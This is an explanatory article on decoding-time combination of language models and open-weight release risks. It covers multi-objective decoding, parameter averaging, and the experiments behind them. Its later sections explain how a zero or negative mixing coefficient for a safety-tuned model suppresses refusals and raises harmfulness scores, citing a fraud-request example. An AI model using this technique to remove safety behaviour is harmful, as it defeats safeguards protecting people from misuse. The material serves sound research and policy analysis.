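# Combining language models at decoding time and the removal of safety behaviour from open-weight releases

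## How language models choose words, and what an open-weight release gives away

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and a separate procedure picks one. Decoding-time combination methods run several models side by side and mix their predictions before the procedure picks a piece. Researchers developed these methods to balance goals such as helpfulness and safety without training a new model for every balance. But whoever runs the mixture sets the balance, and can leave safety out or steer the text away from it. A company that serves a model from its own computers controls this choice, but if it publishes the model's learned numbers, which is called an open-weight release, anyone can download them, run the model and set the balance themselves.

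### From scores to words

A language model works with pieces of text called tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models, reports that their vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive, negative or zero and need not add up to a particular total, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

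Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the step with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

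Decoding means choosing a token from these numbers. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which here is "all". The same input therefore always gives the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. Most systems sample, often with a temperature setting, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more even.

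All three probability columns come from the same four logits. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that the model computes scores, the decoder selects a token, and changing the temperature does not change the scores. The selected token is then added to the text, and the calculation starts again. Because each choice alters the input to the next, a small change in the probabilities for one token can change the rest of the response.

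Temperature favours or disfavours tokens only by their rank. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes the more general case, in which an algorithm changes the logits or probabilities during generation to steer the text towards a desired attribute. For example, the decoder can multiply a second model's logits by a chosen number and add them to the first model's logits.

That chosen number is often called a "weight", but "weights" is also the usual word for the learned numbers inside a model. Here, *parameters* means the learned numbers, and *mixing coefficients* means the numbers that set how strongly each model counts in a combination. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters, which training fixed before release. A mixture of two models needs only two mixing coefficients, and the user can change them between one sentence and the next. "Open-weight" refers only to parameters.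 Setting a safety-tuned model's mixing coefficient to zero alters none of its parameters. The model computes exactly what it did before, but the decoder ignores its output.

### What alignment training changes

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, and the parameters saved at the end of this stage are the pretrained checkpoint. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer requests instead of merely continuing them. Finally, alignment training aims to make the model more helpful and less harmful. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from these judgements to give each response a numerical reward, and the language model then learns to produce responses that earn high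 rewards.

The reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples of what happens when a model pursues it too hard: long, confident answers that score highly without being more useful, or rare tokens repeated because of some quirk in the reward model. Developers therefore charge a price for straying from the starting point. The starting point is the reference model, most often the instruction-tuned one. Training looks for the model π that maximises

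average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one for each possible response, and averages these using the new probabilities. The result is zero when the two models agree completely. It becomes large when the new model puts a lot of probability on something the reference model considered very unlikely.

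The number β sets the price. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its two extremes. As β grows without limit, the trained model stays close to the reference model. As β shrinks to zero, the trained model concentrates on whichever responses earn the highest reward, among those the reference model could produce at all. Between the extremes the best solution has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

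Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a response, *r* its reward, and Z(x) a number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, a refusal and an answer. The reference model refuses 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering. At β = 10, the formula gives a model that refuses 22% of the time. This rises to 40% at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.25, which still leaves a 7% chance of an answer. This kind of training changes the reference model's probabilities but does not reduce any of them to zero, which is one reason to expect that behaviour suppressed by alignment may still be recoverable.

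The formula can also be solved for the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward for a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the aligned model to its probability under the reference model. This comparison requires both models, but anyone who has them can work out which responses alignment training favoured, and by how much, without seeing the reward model.

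Real training only approximates this solution, and the formula is a rough guide at best for models trained without the penalty. Lambert reports that the penalty remains the most popular safeguard against over-training on human preferences, but that many makers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, removed it. They did so because their training runs had grown longer and their rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, were harder to game. Magistral and Skywork OR-1, both from 2025, are examples of models trained without the penalty.

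### What a developer can release

Models can be released with different degrees of openness, though public argument often treats them as either open or closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (an API), downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale and explains why "open-weight" is a better term than "open source" for most downloadable models. Their developers publish the parameters but withhold the training code and data, and the licence may restrict use.

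Neither scale has a separate step for output probabilities or for earlier checkpoints, and for decoding-time combination these matter a good deal. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes the general point that the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which components come out together. Sorted by who controls decoding, the options look like this:

| What outsiders receive | Who controls decoding | What they can do with the predictions |
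|---|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app or website | The host | Nothing; they see finished text |
| An API that returns text | The host, which may let customers adjust settings such as temperature | Nothing beyond those settings |
| An API that also returns output probabilities | The host, but customers can apply selection rules of their own to what it returns | Inspect them, and use them as far as the host's limits allow |
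| The aligned model's parameters | The recipient | Read every logit and change any of them |
| The aligned parameters and the reference or pretrained checkpoint | The recipient | Also compare the model before and after alignment, token by token |
| Parameters, training data and code | The recipient | Also repeat or alter the training itself |

Releasing a model for download gives away much more than offering it through an API. The host of an API can refuse a setting, withhold the probabilities or change its policy later. Someone who downloads the model runs the whole calculation and can use any setting. Releasing the reference model as well is a smaller step, but it supplies the other model needed for the comparison described above.

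Developers differ widely in how much they release. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. The developers published the parameters in all but three cases (Kimi 1.5, Seed-Thinking 1.5 and Hunyuan-TurboS), and in 10 cases they also published all or most of the data. Moonshot AI released both the base and the post-trained checkpoints of Kimi K2. The Olmo 3 team documented the model's whole development and released checkpoints and data for each stage. Researchers value such complete releases because they can study what each stage of training does. These releases also let anyone use the model from before alignment.

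### Safeguards that travel with a download

Two kinds of safeguard help prevent a hosted model from producing harmful responses. Built-in safeguards are part of the model's behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and are stored in its parameters. Service-level safeguards are measures the host applies outside the model, such as filters on users' requests and the model's responses, monitoring for patterns of misuse, and checks on who holds an account.

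Trained refusals are built into a model's parameters, so anyone who copies the parameters copies the refusals too, while filters and account checks stay on the host's machines. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the recipient doesn't have to switch it on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise distinguishes "model-based" defences, which are hard to separate from the model, from "scaffolding-based" ones, which users can trivially disable. It still recommends publishing scaffolding-based defences, because they help against accidents and unskilled misuse and save work for honest developers who want to build a safe product. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss similarly warns that businesses using the models may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around the company's hosted services.

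Safeguards built into a model are released with it, but its new owner may be able to remove them. Tamper resistance, meaning how well a built-in safeguard holds up under deliberate changes to the model, is so far low. Researchers usually test it by fine-tuning the model, which means giving it a short round of further training. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning methods within minutes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can realistically aim only to make removing them laborious. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

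Fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour by changing a model's parameters. Decoding offers another route, because a trained refusal affects the output only by giving certain tokens high probabilities, and the recipient can change those probabilities when decoding. A safeguard could in principle withstand extensive retraining and still be vulnerable to changes in decoding.

### What openness offers and what it costs

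The case for publishing parameters is strong, and not only commercially. Bengio and colleagues note that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small companies and poorer countries will never train one. They can instead download an existing model and adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to a third party. Many more people can look for flaws, although they may not find them. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in January 2025 allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. They also count distributing power more widely as a benefit, and the UK AI Security Institute adds that open models reduce market concentration.

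On the other side, Bengio and colleagues find that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones, and that release is irreversible. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but copies remain on other sites and on private disks. Developers also cannot make users install a repaired version. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. After outsiders found that an April update had made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

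Oversight is also weaker because no one can centrally monitor how people use a downloaded model. After several parties have modified a model, it may be hard to say who is responsible for a harm. Some of the harm is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove a model's safeguards, and the worry is about the few who have both.

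How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues allow that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may well outweigh the added risk. That group may be shrinking relative to the frontier. Their February 2026 report found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed models since January 2025, and that the best were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

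One way to assess a particular release is by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This is sensible because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is easy to get. But marginal risk is hard to estimate before release, when an estimate would be most useful. Bengio and colleagues also point out that many releases can each add an acceptably small amount of risk and together add a large amount.

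## Multi-objective decoding: combining models tuned for different goals

Standard alignment training maximises a single reward, but most people want several things from a model, in varying proportions. A museum guide for children should balance caution and detail differently from a research assistant for doctors. The direct solution is to train a model on a weighted sum of rewards, one for each goal. This works, but each new set of weights requires another training run and another copy of the model.

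Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed multi-objective decoding (MOD) as a way round this in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. Developers train one model per objective and choose the balance between objectives when they run the models. At each step, the decoder combines the models' predictions using mixing coefficients and picks the token with the highest combined score. This avoids a lot of training, because developers rarely pursue more than a handful of objectives but can balance them in unlimited ways.

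### From separate rewards to a mixture of models

The derivation starts from the exact solution for alignment training given earlier. Suppose developers have trained several models from the same reference model, with the same penalty β but a different reward for each. Leaving out the prompt to keep the formulas short, model number *i* satisfies

π_i(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r_i(y) / β) / Z_i

Solving for the reward gives

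r_i(y) = β × log(π_i(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z_i

The last term is the same for every response, so it drops out when the scores become probabilities.

Now choose a mixing coefficient w_i for each objective and add up the rewards:

r(y) = w_1 × r_1(y) + w_2 × r_2(y) + … + w_M × r_M(y)

A model trained on this total would also obey the first formula. Substituting the rewards from the second formula makes the logarithms and exponentials cancel, which leaves

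π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_1(y) / π_ref(y))^w_1 × … × (π_M(y) / π_ref(y))^w_M

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing every value by their sum turns them into probabilities. The reference model appears once at the front and once in each bracket, so overall it has the power 1 − (w_1 + … + w_M). If the coefficients add up to one, this power is zero and the reference model drops out:

π*(y) ∝ π_1(y)^w_1 × π_2(y)^w_2 × … × π_M(y)^w_M

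The formula gives what an ideally retrained model would predict, using only models that already exist. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so in practice the decoder multiplies each model's logits by its coefficient and adds the results. It can use logits instead of log-probabilities because, within one model, the two differ by the same constant for every token, and softmax removes that constant.

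If the coefficients do not sum to one, some of the reference model remains in the mixture. Negative coefficients are also algebraically valid.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, the closing line of an email can begin only with the token "Thanks", "Regards" or "Yours". A model tuned for brevity gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while a model tuned for formality gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

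With equal coefficients of 0.5, the method takes the square root of each probability. The product for "Thanks" is √0.6 × √0.2, or about 0.35. It is 0.30 for "Regards" and 0.22 for "Yours". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.87, gives 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26.

| Coefficient for brevity | Coefficient for formality | Thanks | Regards | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
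| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

When the brevity coefficient is 0.35, "Regards" narrowly scores highest, although neither model ranks it first. Averaging the two models' probabilities would not select it at any setting. When probabilities are multiplied, a token needs a reasonable probability from every model to score well, whereas an average can be high even if one of the models gives the token a very low probability.

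A safety-tuned model with a positive coefficient can therefore nearly rule out a token, but the strength of this effect depends on the coefficient. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001, a coefficient of 0.5 multiplies that token's score by about 0.03, while a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies it by only about 0.5.

### When the guarantee holds

MOD depends on the penalty for straying from the reference model. Shi and colleagues prove that without a suitable penalty, no method that uses only the trained models can combine them reliably. Their simplest example has four possible responses and no penalty. The first model always gives response 1 and the second always gives response 2, and each response scores badly on the other model's reward. Of the two remaining responses, one scores half a point on both rewards and the other scores nothing. The half-point response is the ideal compromise,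 but both models give both remaining responses a probability of zero, so it can't be identified from their predictions.

The Kullback–Leibler penalty avoids this problem because it keeps probabilities above zero wherever the reference model's are, so differences in reward remain visible in the predictions. Several related penalties also work, each with its own combination formula. One gives a weighted harmonic mean instead of a product. The guarantee does not cover reasoning models trained without a penalty, such as Magistral.

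The size of the penalty also affects how much weight each reward gets. If one developer used twice the β of another, the same coefficient would give the first developer's reward half as much weight. Two models downloaded from different places may well differ in this way, so equal coefficients may not give their rewards equal weight.

Real training never reaches the ideal solution. Shi and colleagues show that the loss from combining imperfect models is at most 2 × e^C × L, where L is the largest error in log-probability that any of the models makes on any response, and C limits how far the models have moved from the reference model. With C = 1 and L = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.54, measured in units of β. The bound is useful for short answers, but errors in log-probability can add up over a longer response. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 5 over 500 tokens,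 which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

### Why averaging parameters is different

The main alternative when MOD appeared was "rewarded soups", a method that Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023. It also starts with one model per objective, but averages their parameters in the chosen proportions. This produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The models must all share an architecture and a starting point, because otherwise their parameters do not correspond.

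However, a model's predictions are not a simple function of its parameters. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two parameters and two rewards. The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so averaging the two best solutions gives (2, 0). But the second reward falls off four times as steeply along the second parameter, so the best compromise is closer to its peak, at (2, −0.6). The combined reward is −2.6 there and −3.5 at the simple average.

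Shi and colleagues prove the stronger result that sometimes no weighted average of the parameters gives the right model. They construct a small two-layer network with three possible responses and train three copies, each rewarded for a different response. Because the network multiplies its two layers together, averaging the copies with coefficients λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3 produces logits equal to the squares of those coefficients. For a user whose preferences are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal logits rise in steps of 1/3. Logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 would require coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39 instead of one. Raising all three logits equally only increases that sum. Adding the three copies' logits in proportions of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 gives the ideal logits.

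The same difficulty can appear in a real language model. Its attention layers multiply two sets of parameters, queries and keys, so reversing the signs of both leaves every prediction unchanged. Shi and colleagues tuned a pair of T5 models for relevance and factual accuracy, then reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model. MOD uses only predictions, so the change did not affect it, but parameter averaging became noticeably worse.

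Averaging can still work well. If the models differ only in their final linear layer, the two methods are identical, and rewarded soups has performed well in many experiments. But it has no general guarantee, and the best proportions for averaging the parameters may not match the user's preferences. Bone Soup, a method from Xie and colleagues, improves on it by training each model on a blend of rewards instead of a single one. In their example with two parameters, averaging models trained on 60:40 and 40:60 blends gives (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best compromise.

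### How well it worked with two or three rewards

Shi and colleagues first tested MOD on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write summaries, then used reinforcement learning to make two versions, one rewarded for quality and the other for faithfulness to the post. They tried eleven weightings of the two rewards. MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than both rewarded soups and models retrained for each weighting. In theory, MOD can at best match perfect retraining, so this result suggests that the retrained models were far from optimal.

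The second test used three versions of an assistant, tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD beat rewarded soups on every pair of objectives, but retraining balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did. In a separate safety experiment, a retraining method that learns directly from pairs of responses also did slightly better than MOD. MOD can save a lot of training, but developers who need one particular balance and have the resources to train for it may still get a better model by retraining.

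The paper's best-known figure, a 12.8% improvement over parameter averaging, comes from combining all three assistants with equal coefficients. The average reward was 0.44 for MOD and 0.39 for rewarded soups. The two methods reached these averages quite differently:

| Method, with equal coefficients | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

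MOD was more harmless and funnier but much less helpful. It won at seven of the ten balances tested, and rewarded soups won at the other three, all of which had a helpfulness coefficient of at least 0.4. The percentage improvement means little, because these rewards can be negative and have no natural zero. Adding one point to every score would leave the gap unchanged but shrink the percentage improvement to about 4%.

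High rewards can also come from over-training on a flawed reward model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. They could not directly measure how far MOD's output had moved from the reference model, so they published sample responses instead. However, an independent comparison also favoured MOD over rewarded soups. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tuned one version of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then tested eleven balances between the two goals. They scored each method by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible reward combinations its results match or beat. MOD scored 89.96 and rewarded soups 69.79.

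### Three TÜLU models

The most ambitious experiment combined three existing models from the TÜLU 2 family. One had 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned for coding. The other two had 13 billion parameters each. One was tuned for safety on a dataset from Anthropic, and the other for general response quality. Shi and colleagues tried three sets of coefficients, which they say they did not choose carefully.

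| Model or mixture | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| 0.33 coding, 0.33 safety, 0.34 general | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| 0.57 coding, 0.10 safety, 0.33 general | 55 | 49 | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| 0.75 coding, 0.10 safety, 0.15 general | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

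Every mixture scored higher on reasoning than all three of its components. The last mixture produced far less toxic text than the coding model and scored 7.9% higher on reasoning, 8.3% higher on coding and 33.3% higher on mathematics. The mathematics gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the coding model was by far the weakest of the three components at mathematics and the mixture still scored lower than the other two.

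Equal coefficients almost eliminated toxicity but reduced the coding score to 21.95, lower than that of any single model. An equal mixture of only the coding and safety models scored 36.59 on coding. The coefficients give some control over the result, but users can't predict a mixture's abilities by averaging those of its components, so they have to test each setting.

The experiment also fell outside the assumptions of the derivation. The models had different sizes, so they cannot all have started from the same reference model, and the coding model was trained on worked examples instead of a reward. Shi and colleagues justify including the coding model by assuming that training on examples implicitly maximises some reward. The good results are evidence that MOD can work when its assumptions fail, but the derivation does not explain why.

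### Whole responses and single tokens

In practice, MOD is an approximation even when the models are perfectly trained. The formula for π* applies to complete responses, but there are far too many of these to score one by one. The decoder therefore applies the formula one token at a time, without accounting for whether the models' predictions will agree later in the response.

Suppose two models both begin a letter with "Dear" 60% of the time and "Hello" 40% of the time. After "Dear", the first model continues with "Sir" 90% of the time and "friend" 10%, and the second model does the reverse. After "Hello", both always continue with "there". Combining the first token with equal coefficients gives "Dear" a probability of 60%. Applied to complete greetings, the product rule gives "Dear Sir" and "Dear friend" a score of 0.18 each, because each is unlikely under one of the models, and gives "Hello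 there" a score of 0.4. Dividing by the total gives "Hello there" a probability of 53%, so the exact rule makes "Hello" the more likely opening, unlike the token-by-token method.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a similar effect in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They combined its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who were also authors. They generated 200 completions and scored each with both methods. The token-by-token method gave too much probability to bland endings such as "a great guy", which begin with words that fit either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they asked the model directly for a favourite physicist and author. The whole-response scores correlated strongly with the results (0.958), but the token-by-token scores hardly did (0.090).

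Their remedy is to generate several candidate texts in parallel. The decoder extends each text a step at a time and tracks how well it fits the product of the models' probabilities. At intervals it drops poor candidates and copies good ones. As the number of candidates grows, the results approach the exact rule. With just ten candidates, combinations of two prompts or two models usually beat the better of the pair at tasks such as writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems, though not at multiple-choice questions. When the rule was a product, approximating it more closely generally raised accuracy. Chan and colleagues did not combine models aligned to different goals, so it is uncertain whether MOD would gain as much.

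Token-by-token mixing can fail badly. *EMORL* (2025) compares mixing models' logits in this way with combining their hidden states, the internal representations from which they calculate logits. Mixing logits achieved a combined reward of at most 0.5934 and a fluency score of only 0.1575, because the merged predictions did not form coherent text. This contrasts with the TÜLU results, and users would be wise to read a mixture's output as well as its reward scores.

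### Different vocabularies and the cost of running every model

MOD adds the logits that different models give the same token, so all the models must share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. This rules out many combinations of models from different developers. Chan and colleagues avoid this limit by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for bytes, the small units in which computers store text. This let them combine Llama, Qwen and Phi models, which come from three different companies.

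The other practical burden is that every model has to process every token, so three full models need about three times the memory and computation of one. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory load by using adapters, small sets of extra parameters that turn one shared model into several specialised ones, or by spreading the models over several machines. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), the models share everything except the final layer, so most of the computation happens once and only the calculation of logits is repeated for each objective.

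Speculative decoding saves time by having a fast model propose several tokens, which a slower model then checks all at once. *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) adapts this to mixtures and includes a proof that, with a suitable number of proposed tokens, the adapted method is no slower than the ordinary method for weighted combinations and usually faster. *When to Ensemble* (2025) extends the idea to models with different tokenizers.

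### Later methods

Several successors replace the separate full models with a small guide that adjusts a larger model's predictions without retraining it. An earlier system, GenARM, used a separate guide for each objective and trained each one independently. Lin and colleagues argue that such guides can conflict, so PARM trains a single guide that takes the user's preferences as an input. In the Alpaca-7B comparison, PARM reached a hypervolume of 113.38, ahead of GenARM at 99.34 and MOD at 89.96. PARM also scored highest on how closely the results followed the requested balance, with 2.59 against 2.15 for MOD and 0.80 for GenARM.

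PARM is also faster. With three objectives and guides of 1.1 billion parameters, it took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, compared with 59 seconds for a version of MOD that also used small models as guides. A guide of 7 billion parameters steered a model of 65 billion, so someone who cannot afford to retrain a large model may still be able to change its balance of goals.

Xie and colleagues combine guidance with parameter averaging. They found that a guide can do little if the main model gives all the suitable tokens low probabilities. Their system, MAGE, therefore uses Bone Soup to build a new main model for each balance of goals, merges the guides into one, and uses the merged guide to adjust the main model's predictions.

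*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, which avoids mixing by training one model to follow a balance stated in the prompt as percentages. Xie and colleagues had doubted that this could give fine control, because language models are poor at interpreting small numerical differences in prompts. Lee and colleagues address this by concentrating training on the balances the model currently handles worst. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for retraining at eleven balances. The single model matched or beat the retrained ones. Lee and colleagues did not test MOD, but it needs the same kind of specialised models as rewarded soups, so its training time should be similar to theirs.

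*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a decoder that adjusts the coefficients during generation to protect whichever objective is doing worst. *MATO* (2026) notes that many decoding-time methods need a trained reward model for each preference, which can be hard to obtain as users' preferences change and new goals emerge.

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) puts reward models' scores for each batch of candidate texts on a common scale before combining them. A reward model's scores have no fixed unit, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which response ranks highest, but it gives that model ten times the influence in a weighted sum. Users can also swap the scoring models while the system is running. Of six decoding-time methods, *Swiss-Knife* achieved the best balance between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

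Most of these methods still let whoever runs the model choose how much weight to give safety, and the normal range includes zero. In an example from Lin and colleagues, PARM guides a model's answer to a request for help with fraud. The model declined when harmlessness was the only goal and complied when helpfulness was the only goal.

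## Giving the safety-tuned model a negative coefficient

Changing the mixing coefficients can suppress a safety objective without retraining. A small positive coefficient gives the safety-tuned model little influence, and zero removes it from the mixture. A negative coefficient reverses its influence, so a token scores higher when the safety-tuned model assigns it a lower probability. Shi and colleagues tried this in 2024 with two small models, and the answers scored as more harmful at every step. The result is real, but its scope is limited by the models they used and what the scores measured.

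### Small, zero and negative coefficients

Suppose that a model tuned for helpfulness refuses a certain request 30% of the time, and a model tuned for safety refuses it 95% of the time. If refusing and answering are the only options, the product rule gives these results:

| Coefficient for helpfulness | Coefficient for safety | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 39% |
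| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 6% |
| 2 | −1 | 1% |

With a coefficient of 0.1, the safety-tuned model still makes refusal slightly more likely. A small coefficient can be enough for some purposes, as it was for reducing toxicity in the TÜLU experiment.

With the safety-tuned model's coefficient set to zero, the mixture still refuses 30% of the time. Those refusals come from the helpfulness-tuned model, which may have learned to refuse some requests from its pretraining text or its instruction tuning. The refusal rate at zero therefore depends on how cautious the other models in the mixture are.

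When the safety-tuned model's coefficient is negative, the combined model is less likely to refuse than either model alone. A mixture with positive coefficients cannot achieve this, because its chance of refusal always lies between those of the two models.

The email example has three tokens and coefficients of 2 for the brevity model and −1 for the formality model. The decoder squares each token's probability under the brevity model and divides the result by its probability under the formality model. "Thanks" scores 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8, "Regards" scores 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.3, and "Yours" scores 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02. Dividing each score by the total gives probabilities of about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. The brevity model alone gave "Thanks" only 0.60, so the combination is more extreme than either model.

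For coefficients of 1 + k and −k, the rule can also take this form:

π(y) ∝ π_1(y) × (π_1(y) / π_2(y))^k

The decoder starts from the first model's prediction and amplifies its differences from the second model's. Both models assign "Regards" the same probability, so its ratio is one. Its final probability falls only because the probability of "Thanks" rises so much.

### Subtraction as a way to improve text

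Researchers were already subtracting models before MOD, usually to improve text. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) gave a coefficient of 2 to a model prompted to write formally and a coefficient of −1 to the same model without that prompt. The answer was much more formal than the one the prompt alone produced.

They also tested subtraction as a safety measure, on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the web forum 4chan. Using an existing method, they gave a coefficient of −0.6 to a version of the model prompted to be toxic. For Pythia 12B, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity, which here measures how unlikely the text is under the original model, from 22.9 to 32.4. Llama 2 13B became less toxic without a rise in perplexity.

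Dekoninck and colleagues did better by subtracting only where the toxic version gave a token a higher probability than the original did. They could then subtract much more strongly before the text got worse, although perplexity still rose on all three models at the strongest setting.

Since subtracting a toxic model makes text safer, subtracting a safe one should make it less safe. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that their method could increase toxic content and might even bypass built-in safety filters, but they judge that its benefits outweigh this risk.

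### The experiment with a safety-tuned model

Shi and colleagues used Alpaca-7B as their reference model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. The preference data came from the project behind *BeaverTails* (2023), whose annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Shi and colleagues trained one copy of Alpaca to prefer the more helpful response and another to prefer the safer one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

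They then combined the two copies using five pairs of coefficients, each pair adding up to one. Two existing reward models scored the answers to 200 prompts.

| Coefficient for safety | Coefficient for helpfulness | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −8.26 | 7.28 |
| −1 | 2 | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| −2 | 3 | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| −3 | 4 | −13.78 | 8.68 |
| −4 | 5 | −14.88 | 7.49 |

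Harmlessness fell by 6.62 points in total, and more than half of that drop came with the coefficient's first step below zero. Helpfulness rose slightly and then fell back. The results have no error ranges, so the changes in helpfulness may be due to chance.

The harmlessness scorer sets the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, so the score of −8.26 in the first row means that the helpfulness-tuned copy was already well on the unsafe side by itself. Dai and colleagues had picked Alpaca for their own research partly because it gives both harmless and potentially harmful answers to the same prompts. The experiment shows that subtraction made an already unsafe model worse, but not whether it would overcome the much heavier safety training that many recent models receive.

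The design also changed two things at once. As the safety coefficient fell from 0 to −4, the helpfulness coefficient rose from 1 to 5. The last setting corresponds to a reward of

5 × r_1 − 4 × r_2 = 5 × (r_1 − 0.8 × r_2)

Multiplying a reward by five has the same effect as dividing the penalty β by five. The mixture was therefore moving further from the reference model as well as away from safety. A cleaner test would have held the helpfulness coefficient at one and adjusted the reference model's coefficient to keep the total unchanged.

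Averaging parameters failed at most of these settings. In the published example, it still gave readable text with a safety coefficient of −1, but repeated a single word from −2 downwards. A negative coefficient takes the parameters outside the range between the two trained models, and nothing in training ensures that a network with such parameters still works. MOD runs each model with its trained parameters and extrapolates only from the models' predictions.

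### Does a safe model contain its opposite?

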